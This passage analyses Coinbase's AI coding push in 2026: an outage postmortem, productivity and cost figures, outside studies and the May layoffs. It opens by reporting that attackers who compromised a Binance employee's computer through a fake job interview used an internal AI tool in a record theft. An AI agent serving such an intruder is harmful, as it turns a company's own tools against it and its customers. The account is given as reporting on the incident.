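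Even thorough code review would not stop some kinds of attack. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion from Binance, a rival exchange, in the largest cryptocurrency theft ever, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *We Should Worry About It* (2026). The Block's *CZ calls for crypto security alliance as AI-driven attacks accelerate* (2026) reported that they compromised an employee's computer through a fake job interview and then used one of Binance's internal AI tools in the attack. Binance replaced the money from its own funds.

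This is relevant to Coinbase even though, as far as anyone has reported, it wasn't a bug in AI-written code. An agent that can search many repositories and run commands would be as useful to someone who had taken over an engineer's computer as it is to the engineer, so a company with more of these agents has more to protect. Coinbase's rule that an agent such as CEEcil can't merge its own work may also help, since an intruder would need to get past a person.

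### The outage of 7 May 2026

Two days after Coinbase announced its job cuts, trading on the exchange stopped for about eight hours. Many people blamed AI. The outage is a useful case for checking such claims because Coinbase published a fairly detailed account of what went wrong, *A postmortem of our May 7, 2026 outage* (2026). It gives these times, all US Eastern.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
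| 7:20 PM | Several cooling units fail in one hall of an Amazon data center |
| 7:48 PM | Nearly all trading on Coinbase stops |
| 9:29 PM | Amazon shuts down servers that run the matching engine |
| 12:06 AM | Engineers get enough of the matching engine running again |
| 2:25 AM | Customers can cancel orders |
| 3:49 AM | The exchange reopens fully |
| 9:53 AM | The website and app recover fully |
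| 2:00 PM | The last delayed messages clear |

The matching engine, which pairs buyers with sellers, runs on five servers that each keep a copy of the order book. At least three have to agree before a trade goes through, so the engine can keep running if one or two fail. Coinbase had put all five close together in the same data center because even a short trip across a network would slow down every trade. When the building overheated, three servers went down, and the remaining two couldn't form a majority.

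Amazon divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers that should fail independently. The cooling problem affected one zone, and Amazon said the others in the region kept working, according to Quartz (2026). A standby copy of the engine in another zone could have taken over, but Coinbase had no automatic way to switch to one. The engine also needed to find all five servers at startup, so engineers had to write and release an emergency code change before they could restart it elsewhere.

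Coinbase had enough servers running by 12:06 AM but couldn't reopen its markets for almost four more hours, mainly because of a different fault. Its systems pass messages through Kafka, a widely used program that Amazon runs for its customers. One server manages each stream of messages, and another should take over if it fails, but a defect in Amazon's management software prevented this. The program that calculates fees stopped working, and Coinbase couldn't quote prices without it. Engineers eventually moved the streams by hand. Coinbase had made the problem worse by spreading one group of its Kafka servers over two zones instead of three.

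The company called the length of the outage unacceptable. It said it was improving the standby design for the matching engine, would regularly practice switching over, and would move the two-zone Kafka group to three zones.

### Whether AI was to blame

Critics connected the outage with AI largely because of its timing. Armstrong had just said that nontechnical teams were releasing code to customers, and the engineer and writer Gergely Orosz called this "unfortunate optics," as Protos' *Hot air at AWS causes Coinbase outage* (2026) reported. But Orosz blamed the failure on Coinbase's dependence on Amazon and didn't claim that AI-written code had caused it.

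Gergely Orosz later wrote in *Reliability fail* that it was "incredibly amateurish" for an exchange of Coinbase's size to have no automatic switch to another zone. Uber, where he used to work, was worth about as much in 2016 and regularly practiced moving to another data center. He roughly estimated that the outage interrupted $7 billion of financial activity. He thought it almost comical for Armstrong to boast about AI while the basics were in such poor shape.

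Orosz wrote that no other company had suffered a global outage, but SingleStore's *AWS Outage May 2026* (2026) lists multi-hour outages at the betting company FanDuel and at CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest derivatives markets. SingleStore sells databases and has an interest in making such failures sound common, but if CME was also down for hours, the weakness was less specific to Coinbase than Orosz suggested.

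The postmortem doesn't mention AI and gives no evidence that AI-written code caused the outage. The cooling units and the Kafka defect were Amazon's, and Coinbase's main failure was not having built a backup. Problems at Amazon had already stopped trading on Coinbase for about three hours in October 2025, after which Coinbase promised to review how it spread its systems across regions. The matching engine is also the kind of critical exchange system where, in 2025, Coinbase's engineers said AI was helping them least.

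But a company's account of its own failure can't rule out every connection. The postmortem doesn't identify who or what wrote the startup check that assumed all five servers were present. It also doesn't discuss whether the job cuts left fewer people to respond, or whether AI sped up the recovery, as Witoff's remarks about incident work would suggest.

A fairer criticism is that Coinbase had the wrong priorities. It had seven months after the October outage to build and test an automatic switch, and in that time its leaders talked a lot about how fast they were shipping. This may be a reasonable complaint about management, though the public record doesn't show that work on AI took engineers or money away from reliability. Defects per change also can't measure this kind of risk, because the failure came from work that nobody had done.

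No public report seems to trace a later Coinbase incident to AI-written code. The company has had smaller problems since. Pingoru's *CDP Degraded Performance* (2026), a page from an outage-tracking service, records that some developers received old or delayed data from Coinbase's systems on 30 November. It also lists slow derivatives trading on 20 November and several delays in sending particular coins. None of these entries mentions AI, but status notices rarely identify who wrote the faulty code, so AI-written code could still have been involved.

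WhatsApp analyzed incidents involving its AI-written code, and *WhatsCode* (2025) sorts the failures into four groups: misread context, subtle logic errors, unintended side effects and made-up solutions. Some of the code had passed basic checks and failed only under particular conditions at runtime. Coinbase requires AI's work to always be attributed, which should let it do the same analysis from its own records.

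## How much more software Coinbase produces

Coinbase accepts the risks of AI-written code because it expects more software, or the same software sooner. A high AI-written share doesn't guarantee either. If a team makes ten changes a month by hand and then has AI write nine of the ten, AI's share rises to 90% while the team's output stays at ten. If the team makes 15 changes instead, its output rises by half, but each change might still take three weeks to reach customers, and customers may care about only two of them.

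The value of the work is the hardest of these to measure. In a survey early in the year, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI and how much faster they worked. The answers can differ because people take on different tasks when they have AI. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard for her data that would have taken her days by hand. If she would never have built it by hand, she hasn't saved those days, and the benefit is only what the dashboard is worth to her.

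### Coinbase's own figures

| Figure | What it measures | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| 55% more merged pull requests per engineer since the start of 2026 | Amount | Cursor |
| 7 hours of manual coding saved per developer each week | Time saved | Cursor |
| 20 days from idea to production cut to 1.8 in some teams | Speed | Cursor |
| 39.6 merged pull requests per Mux user in April 2026, against 11.4 | Amount | Coinbase |
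| One pilot finished in 4 days instead of 2 to 4 weeks | Speed | Coinbase |

The first three numbers come from the same customer story as the 75% figure, so both companies again had reason to pick impressive ones. The story's headline credits Cursor with the shorter delivery time, but Claude Code was Coinbase's most used coding tool that summer.

The 55% increase is the most useful of these figures because it covers the whole company, but it has weaknesses. Pull requests vary in size. When the Figma-to-code team split its 85-file pull request into seven, it raised the count sevenfold without producing more software. The figure is also an average per engineer, and Coinbase cut jobs in May. If a tenth of its engineers left, 55% more per engineer would mean about 40% more in total. The average could also rise without anyone working faster if the engineers who left had merged fewer pull requests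 than their colleagues.

The starting date has the opposite effect. AI was already writing about half of Coinbase's code by early 2026, so the 55% leaves out any gains engineers had made before then.

Cursor doesn't explain where the seven-hour figure comes from. If developers estimated the number themselves, it may be well off, because METR has found such estimates quite unreliable. The phrase "manual coding" also suggests that nobody subtracted the time engineers spend instructing agents and checking their work.

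### Mux users and the 100-a-week engineers

Mux users merged about 3.5 times as many pull requests as the baseline. Rodi and Wolf warn that these users were probably high-output engineers who were already keen on AI, so they don't claim that Mux caused the whole difference. He and colleagues found strong self-selection of this kind at a business-software company, where developers who adopted AI early had already been opening nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues.

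It's also unclear which group the average of 39.6 pull requests covers. Rodi and Wolf count more than 600 users, including 335 active users and 197 power users, and 5,068 pull requests merged through Mux that month. Dividing 5,068 by 39.6 gives 128 people, which matches none of those groups. Perhaps the average includes pull requests that Mux users made with other tools. Rodi and Wolf also attribute the 3.5 times figure to power users in the post's opening summary, but to Mux users generally in the main text. If it describes power users, it mostly shows that the heaviest users of a coding tool produce a lot of code.

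Armstrong has given higher figures. In an interview on 27 June 2026, he said that top engineers could complete 100 pull requests a week, according to Wallstreetcn's *Coinbase CEO：AI造出超级程序员，1个人配10个AI上班*. That is one every 24 minutes in a 40-hour week, and about 38 times the baseline for Mux. These engineers are unlikely to be 38 times as productive as their colleagues. According to the same Chinese summary, AI raises the amount of code each developer delivers by "two times", which could mean double or triple. Either increase is well above 55%, so Armstrong may have been counting something else or starting from an earlier date.

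Pull request counts don't compare well between companies either. The average developer in He and colleagues' study opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, more than the average Mux user merged that month, but this doesn't show that ordinary developers in the study outperform Coinbase's most enthusiastic users of AI.

### From 20 days to 1.8

Coinbase prefers to measure the time from an idea to a feature that customers can use. Cursor reports that this time fell from 20 days to 1.8 for Turakhia's team. According to Arize, the drop applies to simple mobile bugs and features, which used to take 20 to 25 days. Larger projects presumably take longer.

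Most of the 20 days a simple bug fix took was spent waiting for someone to schedule it, review it or build the app. Turakhia's team stopped requiring sprints (fixed planning periods, often two weeks), daily meetings and formal handoffs from designers. It also cut build times from 30–40 minutes to under a minute by moving builds to cloud machines that reuse earlier results. A team could do much of this without AI. In February 2026 Coinbase reported that two shared layers of software had made it three times faster to ship certain blockchain products, and its summary of that work doesn't mention AI.

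A team can also deliver changes much faster without producing proportionally more of them. The number of changes in progress equals the number finished per day multiplied by the days each one takes. A team that finishes one change a day, with each taking 20 days, has 20 in progress. If it then finishes 1.55 a day and each takes 1.8 days, it has about three in progress. Delivery is 11 times faster but output is only 55% higher, and the rest of the speedup comes from having fewer changes in progress.

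Speed is still valuable in itself. If the withdrawal box pays out one dollar instead of a thousand, customers are much better off with a fix in two days than in three weeks.

The Figma-to-code pilot, a smaller example, took four days and supposedly saved two to four weeks. That saving is based on an estimate of how long such work normally takes. Nobody built the same feature by hand for comparison.

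### What 1,200 employee equivalents could mean

Witoff has also measured AI output in employee equivalents, each being the amount that one employee would otherwise have to produce. He put Coinbase's AI at about 1,200 employee equivalents in mid-2026 and expected 100,000 by 2030.

Cursor counts over 2,400 developers at Coinbase. If all the AI's work is engineering, 1,200 employee equivalents is half an employee per developer, so an engineer with AI produces 1.5 times as much as one without it. This is close to the 55% increase in pull requests, but the match may be a coincidence. The 1.5 is relative to having no AI, whereas the 55% is relative to January, when engineers already had a lot of AI. If AI had raised output by 20% before January, another 55% would bring output to 1.86 times the original level and AI's contribution to about 2,060 employee equivalents.

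The seven hours a week add up to 16,800 hours across 2,400 engineers, or 420 full-time jobs, far fewer than Witoff's 1,200. His figure would require 48,000 hours a week, or 20 per engineer.

Both figures could be right. Suppose an engineer's agents do work each week that would take a person 20 hours, which is half an employee's work. Without the agents, she would have done only 12 hours of that work herself. She spends five hours instructing them and checking their output, so she saves seven hours.

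Coinbase doesn't seem to have published how it calculates employee equivalents. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) describes one possible method. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has another AI estimate how long a person would have needed to do the work in each Devin session. It discards sessions with no merged pull requests and gives no credit for anything the user had already worked out. Cognition tested the system against estimates from 126 users. About half of the AI's estimates were within a factor of two of the users', and the users' estimates totaled 1.4 times the AI's.

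So even a careful count of employee equivalents has a wide margin of error. Cognition also warns that hours don't measure business value. A week's work on a project that the company later cancels still counts as a full week. If Coinbase instead converts tokens or agent sessions into employee equivalents, its figure could include work that nobody used.

Coinbase's claim that two or three people can now do the work of ten implies a much larger gain, with each person producing 3.3 to 5 times as much as before. Armstrong gives a similar range in the Wallstreetcn summary, with teams of ten shrinking to between two and four people. If all 2,400 engineers had improved this much, AI would be adding the equivalent of 5,600 to 9,600 people, not 1,200. The claim probably describes the best teams, or projects that suit AI especially well. Some of the gain may also come from having fewer people to coordinate.

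AI's output has to grow about 83-fold to get from 1,200 to 100,000, which takes 6.4 doublings. Counting from mid-2026, it would have to double every 6.6 months to reach 100,000 by the start of 2030, or every 8.5 months to reach it by the end of that year.

AI use can grow that fast, and Witoff says Coinbase's use of agents has already grown a hundredfold. Useful output would be harder to increase that much. With today's 2,400 engineers, 100,000 employee equivalents would be about 42 per engineer. If checking a piece of work takes only 5% of the time needed to produce it by hand, each engineer would have 83 hours of checking a week. AI would therefore have to do most of the checking too, and Coinbase would need to find 83 times as much work worth giving it. The forecast seems plausible for the amount of AI Coinbase will run, but much less plausible for the amount of software its customers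 will get.

### What the AI costs

For a while Coinbase had almost no limits on AI spending, and the bill went up. Turakhia said in *How Firms Like Coinbase Are Building Coding Agents* that spending had since fallen while token use kept rising, but he declined to give amounts. BeInCrypto's *What Will Be AI’s Biggest Bottleneck?* reports that Armstrong has described costs as flat while token use grew exponentially. In a post in late June 2026, however, he said the company had cut costs "nearly in half". His two statements may cover different periods.

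Much of the saving comes from sending work to cheaper models. An internal router can choose among models from several companies for each engineer's request. It might send a request to rename a button to a cheap model and a subtle bug in withdrawals to an expensive one. Armstrong wrote that Coinbase was "experimenting with defaulting to" GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.7, two Chinese models that anyone can download, according to *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low*. The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models* reported that he had already moved the company to them. Engineers can still choose another model.

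Armstrong also recommends starting new sessions often. An LLM reprocesses the earlier conversation as a session continues, so long sessions get expensive. He expects employees who spend a lot on AI to show results. Stricter limits for everyone would have had little effect, since 91% of developers never reached the old ones.

If Coinbase doubled its token use while halving its spending, it would be paying 75% less per token. Armstrong expects prices to fall further, with 80% of AI work moving within 18 months to models that are 99% cheaper. The same amount of work would then cost about 21% of what it does now, nearly all of it for the 20% that didn't move. But a cheap model that needs three attempts uses more tokens and more of an engineer's time, so growing token use doesn't prove that Coinbase is producing more software.

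Coinbase hasn't given a dollar figure for its AI spending. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose by a factor of only about 1.7 over those months, so the AI cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

At $856 a month each, AI for 2,400 engineers would cost Coinbase about $25 million a year. That is roughly $20,500 for each of Witoff's 1,200 employee equivalents, or $59,000 for each of the 420 jobs implied by the seven hours. Both figures are far below the cost of an experienced American software engineer. Coinbase's actual spending could be quite different, but AI could be worth the money even if Witoff's figure is several times too high.

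### What researchers have measured elsewhere

People who doubt that AI speeds up programmers often cite METR's randomized trial from early 2025, in which developers added more lines of code with AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces its abstract. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. When allowed to use AI, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and they took 19% longer. The result was important at the time, but those models are now several generations old.

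METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first one. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both results are compatible with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable, largely because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before.

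AI can speed up individual tasks much more. METR (2026) analyzed how seven of its own technical staff used Claude Code in January 2026 and estimated that it made the tasks they used it for 1.5 to 13 times faster. It treats this as a rough upper limit on their overall gain. If AI makes eight hours of work in a 40-hour week ten times faster, that work takes 0.8 hours. The engineer saves 7.2 hours and can do about 1.22 times as much in total. So a tenfold speedup on some tasks is compatible with the seven hours a week that Coinbase's developers are supposed to save.

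The best comparison for Coinbase's 55% is probably a study of Microsoft, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026). It covers tens of thousands of engineers who could use Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, a similar agent. The researchers used the output of engineers who had neither tool to predict what adopters would have merged without one. Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with a plausible range of 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain lasted through the four months of the study. The adopters already had AI in their code editors, as Coinbase's engineers did in January 2026, so the 24% is an additional gain from agents.

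Heavier use was associated with larger gains. In weeks when engineers used an agent on five or more days, they merged 50% more than in weeks when they didn't use one. But Murphy-Hill and colleagues caution that engineers may also have had easier work in those weeks. All three work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

He and colleagues found a larger effect at a company where engineers had unlimited AI budgets and had been told to double their output. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, their main estimate was that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46, though some of their other methods gave smaller effects. Developers weren't just splitting up their work, because the median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. The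 gain was about 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. That difference matters for Coinbase because it has a lot of older code.

Coinbase's 55% is a simple before-and-after comparison, like the 2.09. If adjusting for other causes reduced it by the same proportion, about 23% would remain, close to the result for Microsoft. This is only a rough guide, but AI's contribution to Coinbase's output since January is more likely to be between 20% and 50% than several hundred percent.

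### Builds, review and deciding what to make

An increase in pull requests doesn't lead to an equal increase in finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of line completion, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

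| What they counted | Output compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but made only 30% more releases, which are packaged versions of a program for people to use. Their projects were public, so the exact numbers may not apply inside a company. But if Coinbase is at all similar, its customers will have seen a smaller increase than the 55% increase in pull requests.

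The gain shrinks because people still have to do the later stages of the work. For example, a hypothetical team can think of 25 worthwhile changes a week, write 10, build and test 15, and review 20, so it ships 10. If AI lets it write 100, it ships only 15, because that is all it can build and test. Faster builds raise this to 20, and faster review raises it to 25, where the supply of worthwhile changes becomes the limit. The team then ships 2.5 times as much as before, although it writes code ten times faster.

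Demirer and colleagues describe this more formally with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, neither can replace the other at all, like left and right shoes. They estimate 0.25 for AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. If the two matter equally, which is an assumption made here only to simplify the example, the formula is:

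output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−⅓)

Code, human effort and output all start at 1, and the exponent of −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and even an unlimited amount can't raise it further. If the amount of code and the effectiveness of human effort both double, output doubles.

Coinbase has followed this pattern. In October 2025 Cesmat told Syntax that code review had become the bottleneck. Turakhia says slow builds held up the Wallet team first, and once builds were faster the team concentrated on checking whether the software worked. He says the constraint now is increasingly deciding what to build and why it matters. Rodi and Wolf say another constraint is the number of tasks one engineer can manage at once.

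Cursor also reports that the time from an idea to a first pull request fell from eight days to under 30 minutes. If this applies to the same work as the drop from 20 days to 1.8, nearly all of the 1.8 days now comes after the first pull request, and an agent that wrote code instantly would save less than half an hour.

Review can become a problem even when a company's output rises. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The company kept up largely by handing review to AI. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. The developers' individual gains lasted, but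 review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains.

MIT Sloan quotes Demirer advising companies to find where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help there. Coinbase has done this with builds, testing and security checks. Deciding what to build is harder to speed up, because a team may have to wait weeks to learn whether customers like a feature.

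The Wallet rebuild avoided that problem because the two engineers were copying an existing app. Their week would look extremely productive if measured by pull requests, but customers got nothing from an app that was only 85% finished.

Even software that ships may not find users. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that the total number of new apps had risen since mid-2025. But people's total use of new apps in the three months after launch hadn't increased in any of the four marketplaces. The apps may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them. Coinbase has a large audience, so its new features have a much better chance of being noticed than an unknown developer's app. Coinbase could show how much those features are worth by publishing how many customers use them, but its public figures on AI are about how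 much its engineers produce and how quickly.

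## The May 2026 layoffs and the move to smaller, more senior teams

If each engineer produces more software, a company can ship more of it or employ fewer engineers. On 5 May 2026, ten weeks before Witoff's interview, Coinbase announced it was cutting about 700 jobs, or 14% of its staff. Armstrong named AI as one of two reasons for the cuts.

The other reason Armstrong gave for the layoffs was the weak crypto market. In a memo he also posted on X, he wrote that Coinbase had to adjust its costs now to come out of the slump leaner. On AI, he wrote that engineers were doing in days what used to take a team weeks, and that nontechnical teams were releasing code to customers. Banking Dive quotes his view that "the biggest risk now is not taking action." Coinbase's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission that day, lists market conditions first and "the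 AI era" second.

### Fewer layers and bigger teams

Armstrong also changed Coinbase's reporting structure so that there would be at most five layers of staff below him and Choi, the chief operating officer, and each leader would have 15 or more direct reports. There would be no "pure managers," as everyone who led people would also have to do some of the team's work, which Armstrong compared to being a player-coach.

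Fifteen employees per manager is high but not extraordinary. *Coinbase didn't just lay off 14% of its staff due to AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares it with Gallup's average of 12.1, up from 10.9 in 2024, and with 50 on a new engineering team at Meta.

A flatter structure could account for a good part of the 700 jobs cut, even if Coinbase had not used AI to write code. Coinbase had 4,988 employees in March. A company that size needs about 620 managers if each has eight reports, and about 330 if each has 15. Eight is only an example, since Coinbase's earlier average doesn't seem to be public, and some former managers may have stayed on as engineers.

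Armstrong justified it by saying that "layers slow things down and create coordination tax." The same reasoning favors small teams. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to keep each other informed, while three people form three. If AI lets three people do the work of ten, as Coinbase says of some teams, most of that coordination disappears.

Coinbase also planned to try one-person teams. Bloomberg's *Coinbase to Cut 14% of Staff, Citing Volatile Markets and AI* (2026) reports that each person would combine the jobs of engineer, designer and product manager. This would remove handoffs between those roles, but the person would have no teammate to notice mistakes.

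### Who lost their jobs

Laid-off employees in the United States received at least 16 weeks' pay, plus two weeks for each year they had worked at Coinbase. They also received the next batch of shares due to them and six months of health insurance. Coinbase expected this to cost $50 million to $60 million. In its second-quarter filing, Coinbase (2026) reported an actual charge of $52.4 million, or about $75,000 per person.

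Witoff has said that many of those laid off were junior developers, and that marketing, legal, support and compliance also lost people. Coinbase doesn't appear to have published a breakdown, but its spending on staff gives a rough check. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals in the filing minus the second-quarter figures.

| Staff costs | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Change |
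|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and development | $348 million | $303 million | −13% |
| General and administrative | $193 million | $172 million | −11% |
| Sales and marketing | $39 million | $30 million | −24% |
| Total | $581 million | $504 million | −13% |

Sales and marketing shrank the most, which fits Witoff's account. Technology shrank at the same rate as the total, so Coinbase doesn't seem to have singled out engineers. But if many of those who left were junior developers, who earn less than senior ones, technology lost more than 13% of its people. The figures are also imprecise because the cuts came five weeks into the second quarter, and bonuses and payroll taxes vary by season.

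### What it means to blame AI

An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut for which the employer names AI as a reason. Coinbase's cut fits this definition whatever the actual cause, because the term describes only what the employer said. Such a statement could mean several things.

AI is the cause of a layoff if the company would have kept the workers had it not used AI. For example, an insurer with steady sales might dismiss 50 clerks because AI agents now process the claims the clerks used to handle.

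AI can also help a company cope with a cut it would have made anyway. If the insurer loses a third of its customers, it may have to dismiss 50 people whether or not it uses AI. With AI, the remaining staff can keep all its products running, while without AI the insurer might have had to drop some.

Or AI may be only a justification. The insurer dismisses 50 people to save money, AI does very little of their work, and the chief executive talks about AI because it sounds better than losing customers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calls this "AI washing." Aleksandar Tomic, an associate dean at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it is tempting because investors dislike hearing about business problems, but a company's share price may go up if it says it is becoming more efficient.

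A layoff can also have both causes. A company might cut 400 jobs because of a slump and another 300 because AI made it possible, then announce 700 and give both reasons. To separate the two effects, we need to know what Coinbase would have done in the same slump without AI. Its history helps, because it has been through a slump before.

### The case for the crypto slump

Coinbase cut about 1,100 jobs, or 18% of its staff, in June 2022, and about 950 more, or 20%, in January 2023. Both cuts followed a fall in the crypto market. Coinbase didn't attribute either to AI, and the first came before OpenAI released ChatGPT. So a 14% cut in 2026 is in line with Coinbase's past behavior.

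Coinbase's finances had worsened. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue was $1.41 billion, 31% less than a year earlier, and revenue from consumers' trades had fallen by 48%. It lost $394 million that quarter. The Block's *Coinbase cuts 14% of staff as it navigates downturn* (2026) reported a loss of $667 million for the previous quarter.

Those losses make Coinbase's finances look worse than they were, because they include declines in the value of the crypto it owns. Its adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit that excludes those declines, interest, taxes and some other costs, was about $303 million in the first quarter, down roughly two-thirds from a year earlier. At the end of June the company had about $8.6 billion in cash and similar assets, so it could have afforded to keep the 700 people it laid off.

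Two days after the memo, on Coinbase's *First Quarter 2026 Analyst Call* (2026), an analyst asked how the company had arrived at 14% after cutting somewhat more in the last slump. Haas, the chief financial officer, answered that Coinbase manages total dollars rather than headcount and had wanted to bring spending back to about its 2025 level. The company had also promised investors that it would keep adjusted EBITDA positive and match its expenses to its revenue opportunities.

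Companies size cuts this way when they want to save money. If Coinbase had based the number on what AI could do, we would expect it to have worked out which tasks agents could take over and how many jobs that came to. Haas didn't describe anything like that.

She did mention AI later, when another analyst asked what would happen to costs if the market recovered. She expected very little growth in fixed costs for the rest of the year because AI would make all of Coinbase's teams more efficient. Her two answers suggest that the slump largely determined the size of the cut, while AI made Coinbase confident that it could manage without the people it laid off and wouldn't have to replace them soon.

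The timing of Coinbase's hiring also points to the slump.

| When | Employees |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | About 4,280 |
| September 2025 | 4,795 |
| December 2025 | 4,951 |
| March 2026 | 4,988 |
| After the cut | 4,321 |

The first figure is an inference from Markets Media's *Coinbase Third Quarter Revenue Rises 25%*, which gives the September total and a 12% increase over the quarter. The last two are from SiliconANGLE. Between mid-2025 and March 2026, AI's share of Coinbase's new code rose from perhaps a fifth to over half, and the company added about 700 people before cutting about the same number. If AI was making employees unnecessary, it's odd that Coinbase was still adding them so late.

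Some of the growth in headcount came from Coinbase's purchase of the derivatives exchange Deribit in August 2025 and from moving some customer support work from outside contractors to its own employees. Coinbase now offers more products than it did in mid-2025 with about the same number of people, which is some evidence that each person gets more done.

Coding agents improved a great deal over the winter, so Coinbase's managers could honestly have concluded in spring 2026 that they needed fewer people, even though they had been hiring in the fall.

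Other companies' announcements don't show whether AI or falling coin prices led to Coinbase's layoffs. Crypto.com, which was in the same slump as Coinbase, cut about 180 jobs in March, and its chief executive, Kris Marszalek, wrote that companies that didn't turn to AI immediately would fail. Snap also cited AI when it laid people off, and it isn't a crypto company, so falling coin prices can't explain every such announcement.

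### Costs since the cut

SiliconANGLE reported that Coinbase's adjusted expenses fell 9% in the second quarter, to $1.03 billion. But Coinbase spent 23% more on technology staff than a year earlier, although their average number rose only 3%. Some of that increase comes from accounting, because Coinbase treated less of its engineers' pay as an investment in software and more as an immediate expense. Still, the company wasn't yet paying less for engineering than it had when people wrote most of its code.

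In its second-quarter filing, Coinbase forecast that its main expenses for 2026 would be slightly higher than in 2025 because of the rewards it pays customers for holding USDC, a digital coin worth one dollar. So the layoffs were meant to offset a rise in spending rather than bring it far below the 2025 level.

By the third quarter the savings were easier to see. Operating expenses were $1.15 billion, 17% lower than a year before, according to the German stock-market report *Coinbase-Aktie sackt ab* (2026). A similar report, *Coinbase Aktie* (2026), gives a lowered forecast of $4.15 billion to $4.30 billion for the year's adjusted expenses. But revenue had fallen 35%, about twice as much as expenses. Coinbase announced net income of $719 million, of which $715 million matched gains on its own crypto. Adjusted net income, which excludes those gains, was $78 million.

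A recovery in the crypto market would test the AI explanation better than any of these figures. The January 2023 cut left Coinbase with roughly 3,800 people, if 950 was exactly 20%, and by March 2026 its headcount had grown by almost a third. If trading picks up and Coinbase stays near 4,300 people while its business grows, AI has probably replaced hiring that a recovery would once have brought. If Coinbase hires hundreds of people again, the May cut will look much more like the ones in 2022 and 2023.

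### From AI-written code to fewer engineers

People who cite the 95% figure to explain the layoffs usually skip several steps. The full argument is something like this:

1. AI writes nearly all of Coinbase's code.
2. Writing code was what limited the company's output.
3. The company needs no more software than before.
4. The remaining staff can direct the agents and check their work.
5. Therefore Coinbase needs fewer engineers, and more of them should be senior.

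The first premise leaves out Witoff's "or with", and AI's share of the text was more likely 70% to 90%. But the argument doesn't depend on a share that high. If engineers left at the same rate as everyone else, 86 remained for every 100 before, and each would have to produce 16% more to keep output the same. AI plausibly added 20% to 50% to Coinbase's output over the first half of 2026, so even the low end would make up for the cut.

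The second premise is wrong if taken literally, because builds and code review have also slowed Coinbase's teams. The company can answer that it has been speeding up both, and that it needs only 16% more output from each engineer.

A bigger gap in the argument is that many of the people who lost their jobs weren't engineers. AI's share of the code doesn't show how many lawyers or compliance officers an exchange needs. AI may well do part of their work, and Armstrong wrote that Coinbase was automating many of its workflows, but the company has published far less to support that separate claim than it has about code.

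The third premise involves both AI and the slump. Most companies want more software than they can build, so cheaper software can lead them to hire. If AI halves the work per feature and a company then wants three times as many features, it needs 1.5 times as many engineers. Coinbase has plenty it wants to build. It has recently added stock trading and prediction markets, where customers bet on future events, and Haas told analysts that the company had wanted to preserve its product plans.

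On the other hand, a new trading feature earns less when fewer customers are trading, and Coinbase's revenue had just fallen by almost a third. The slump therefore made the premise roughly true in May 2026. AI raised what each engineer could produce, and the slump gave Coinbase a reason to use part of that gain to cut costs instead of building more features. In a boom, the same tools might have led it to hire more engineers. It therefore seems better to read both of Armstrong's reasons in the memo as real than to treat either as a cover for the other.

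The fourth premise is the hardest to check from outside. The average engineer merges 55% more pull requests than in January, and there are fewer colleagues to review them. A leader who meets with each of 15 reports for half an hour a week spends 7.5 hours on that before any engineering, reviewing or planning. Coinbase would reply that agents now read every line and that senior engineers are better at judging the results. Both may be true, but without figures on how many faults reached customers before and after the cut, we can't tell whether the remaining staff are keeping up.

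The four premises, if true, explain why Coinbase could employ fewer engineers, but not why those engineers should be more senior. If senior engineers cost twice as much as junior ones, the budget for 50 of them would pay for 100 juniors, and an LLM can supply much of what juniors lack, such as knowledge of a programming language or of an unfamiliar part of the codebase. The case for senior engineers also assumes that engineers now contribute mainly judgment, and that judgment comes mostly from experience.

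### "Taste" and "battle scars"

Witoff's reasons for wanting senior engineers are close to that premise. He talks about their "taste" and their "battle scars."

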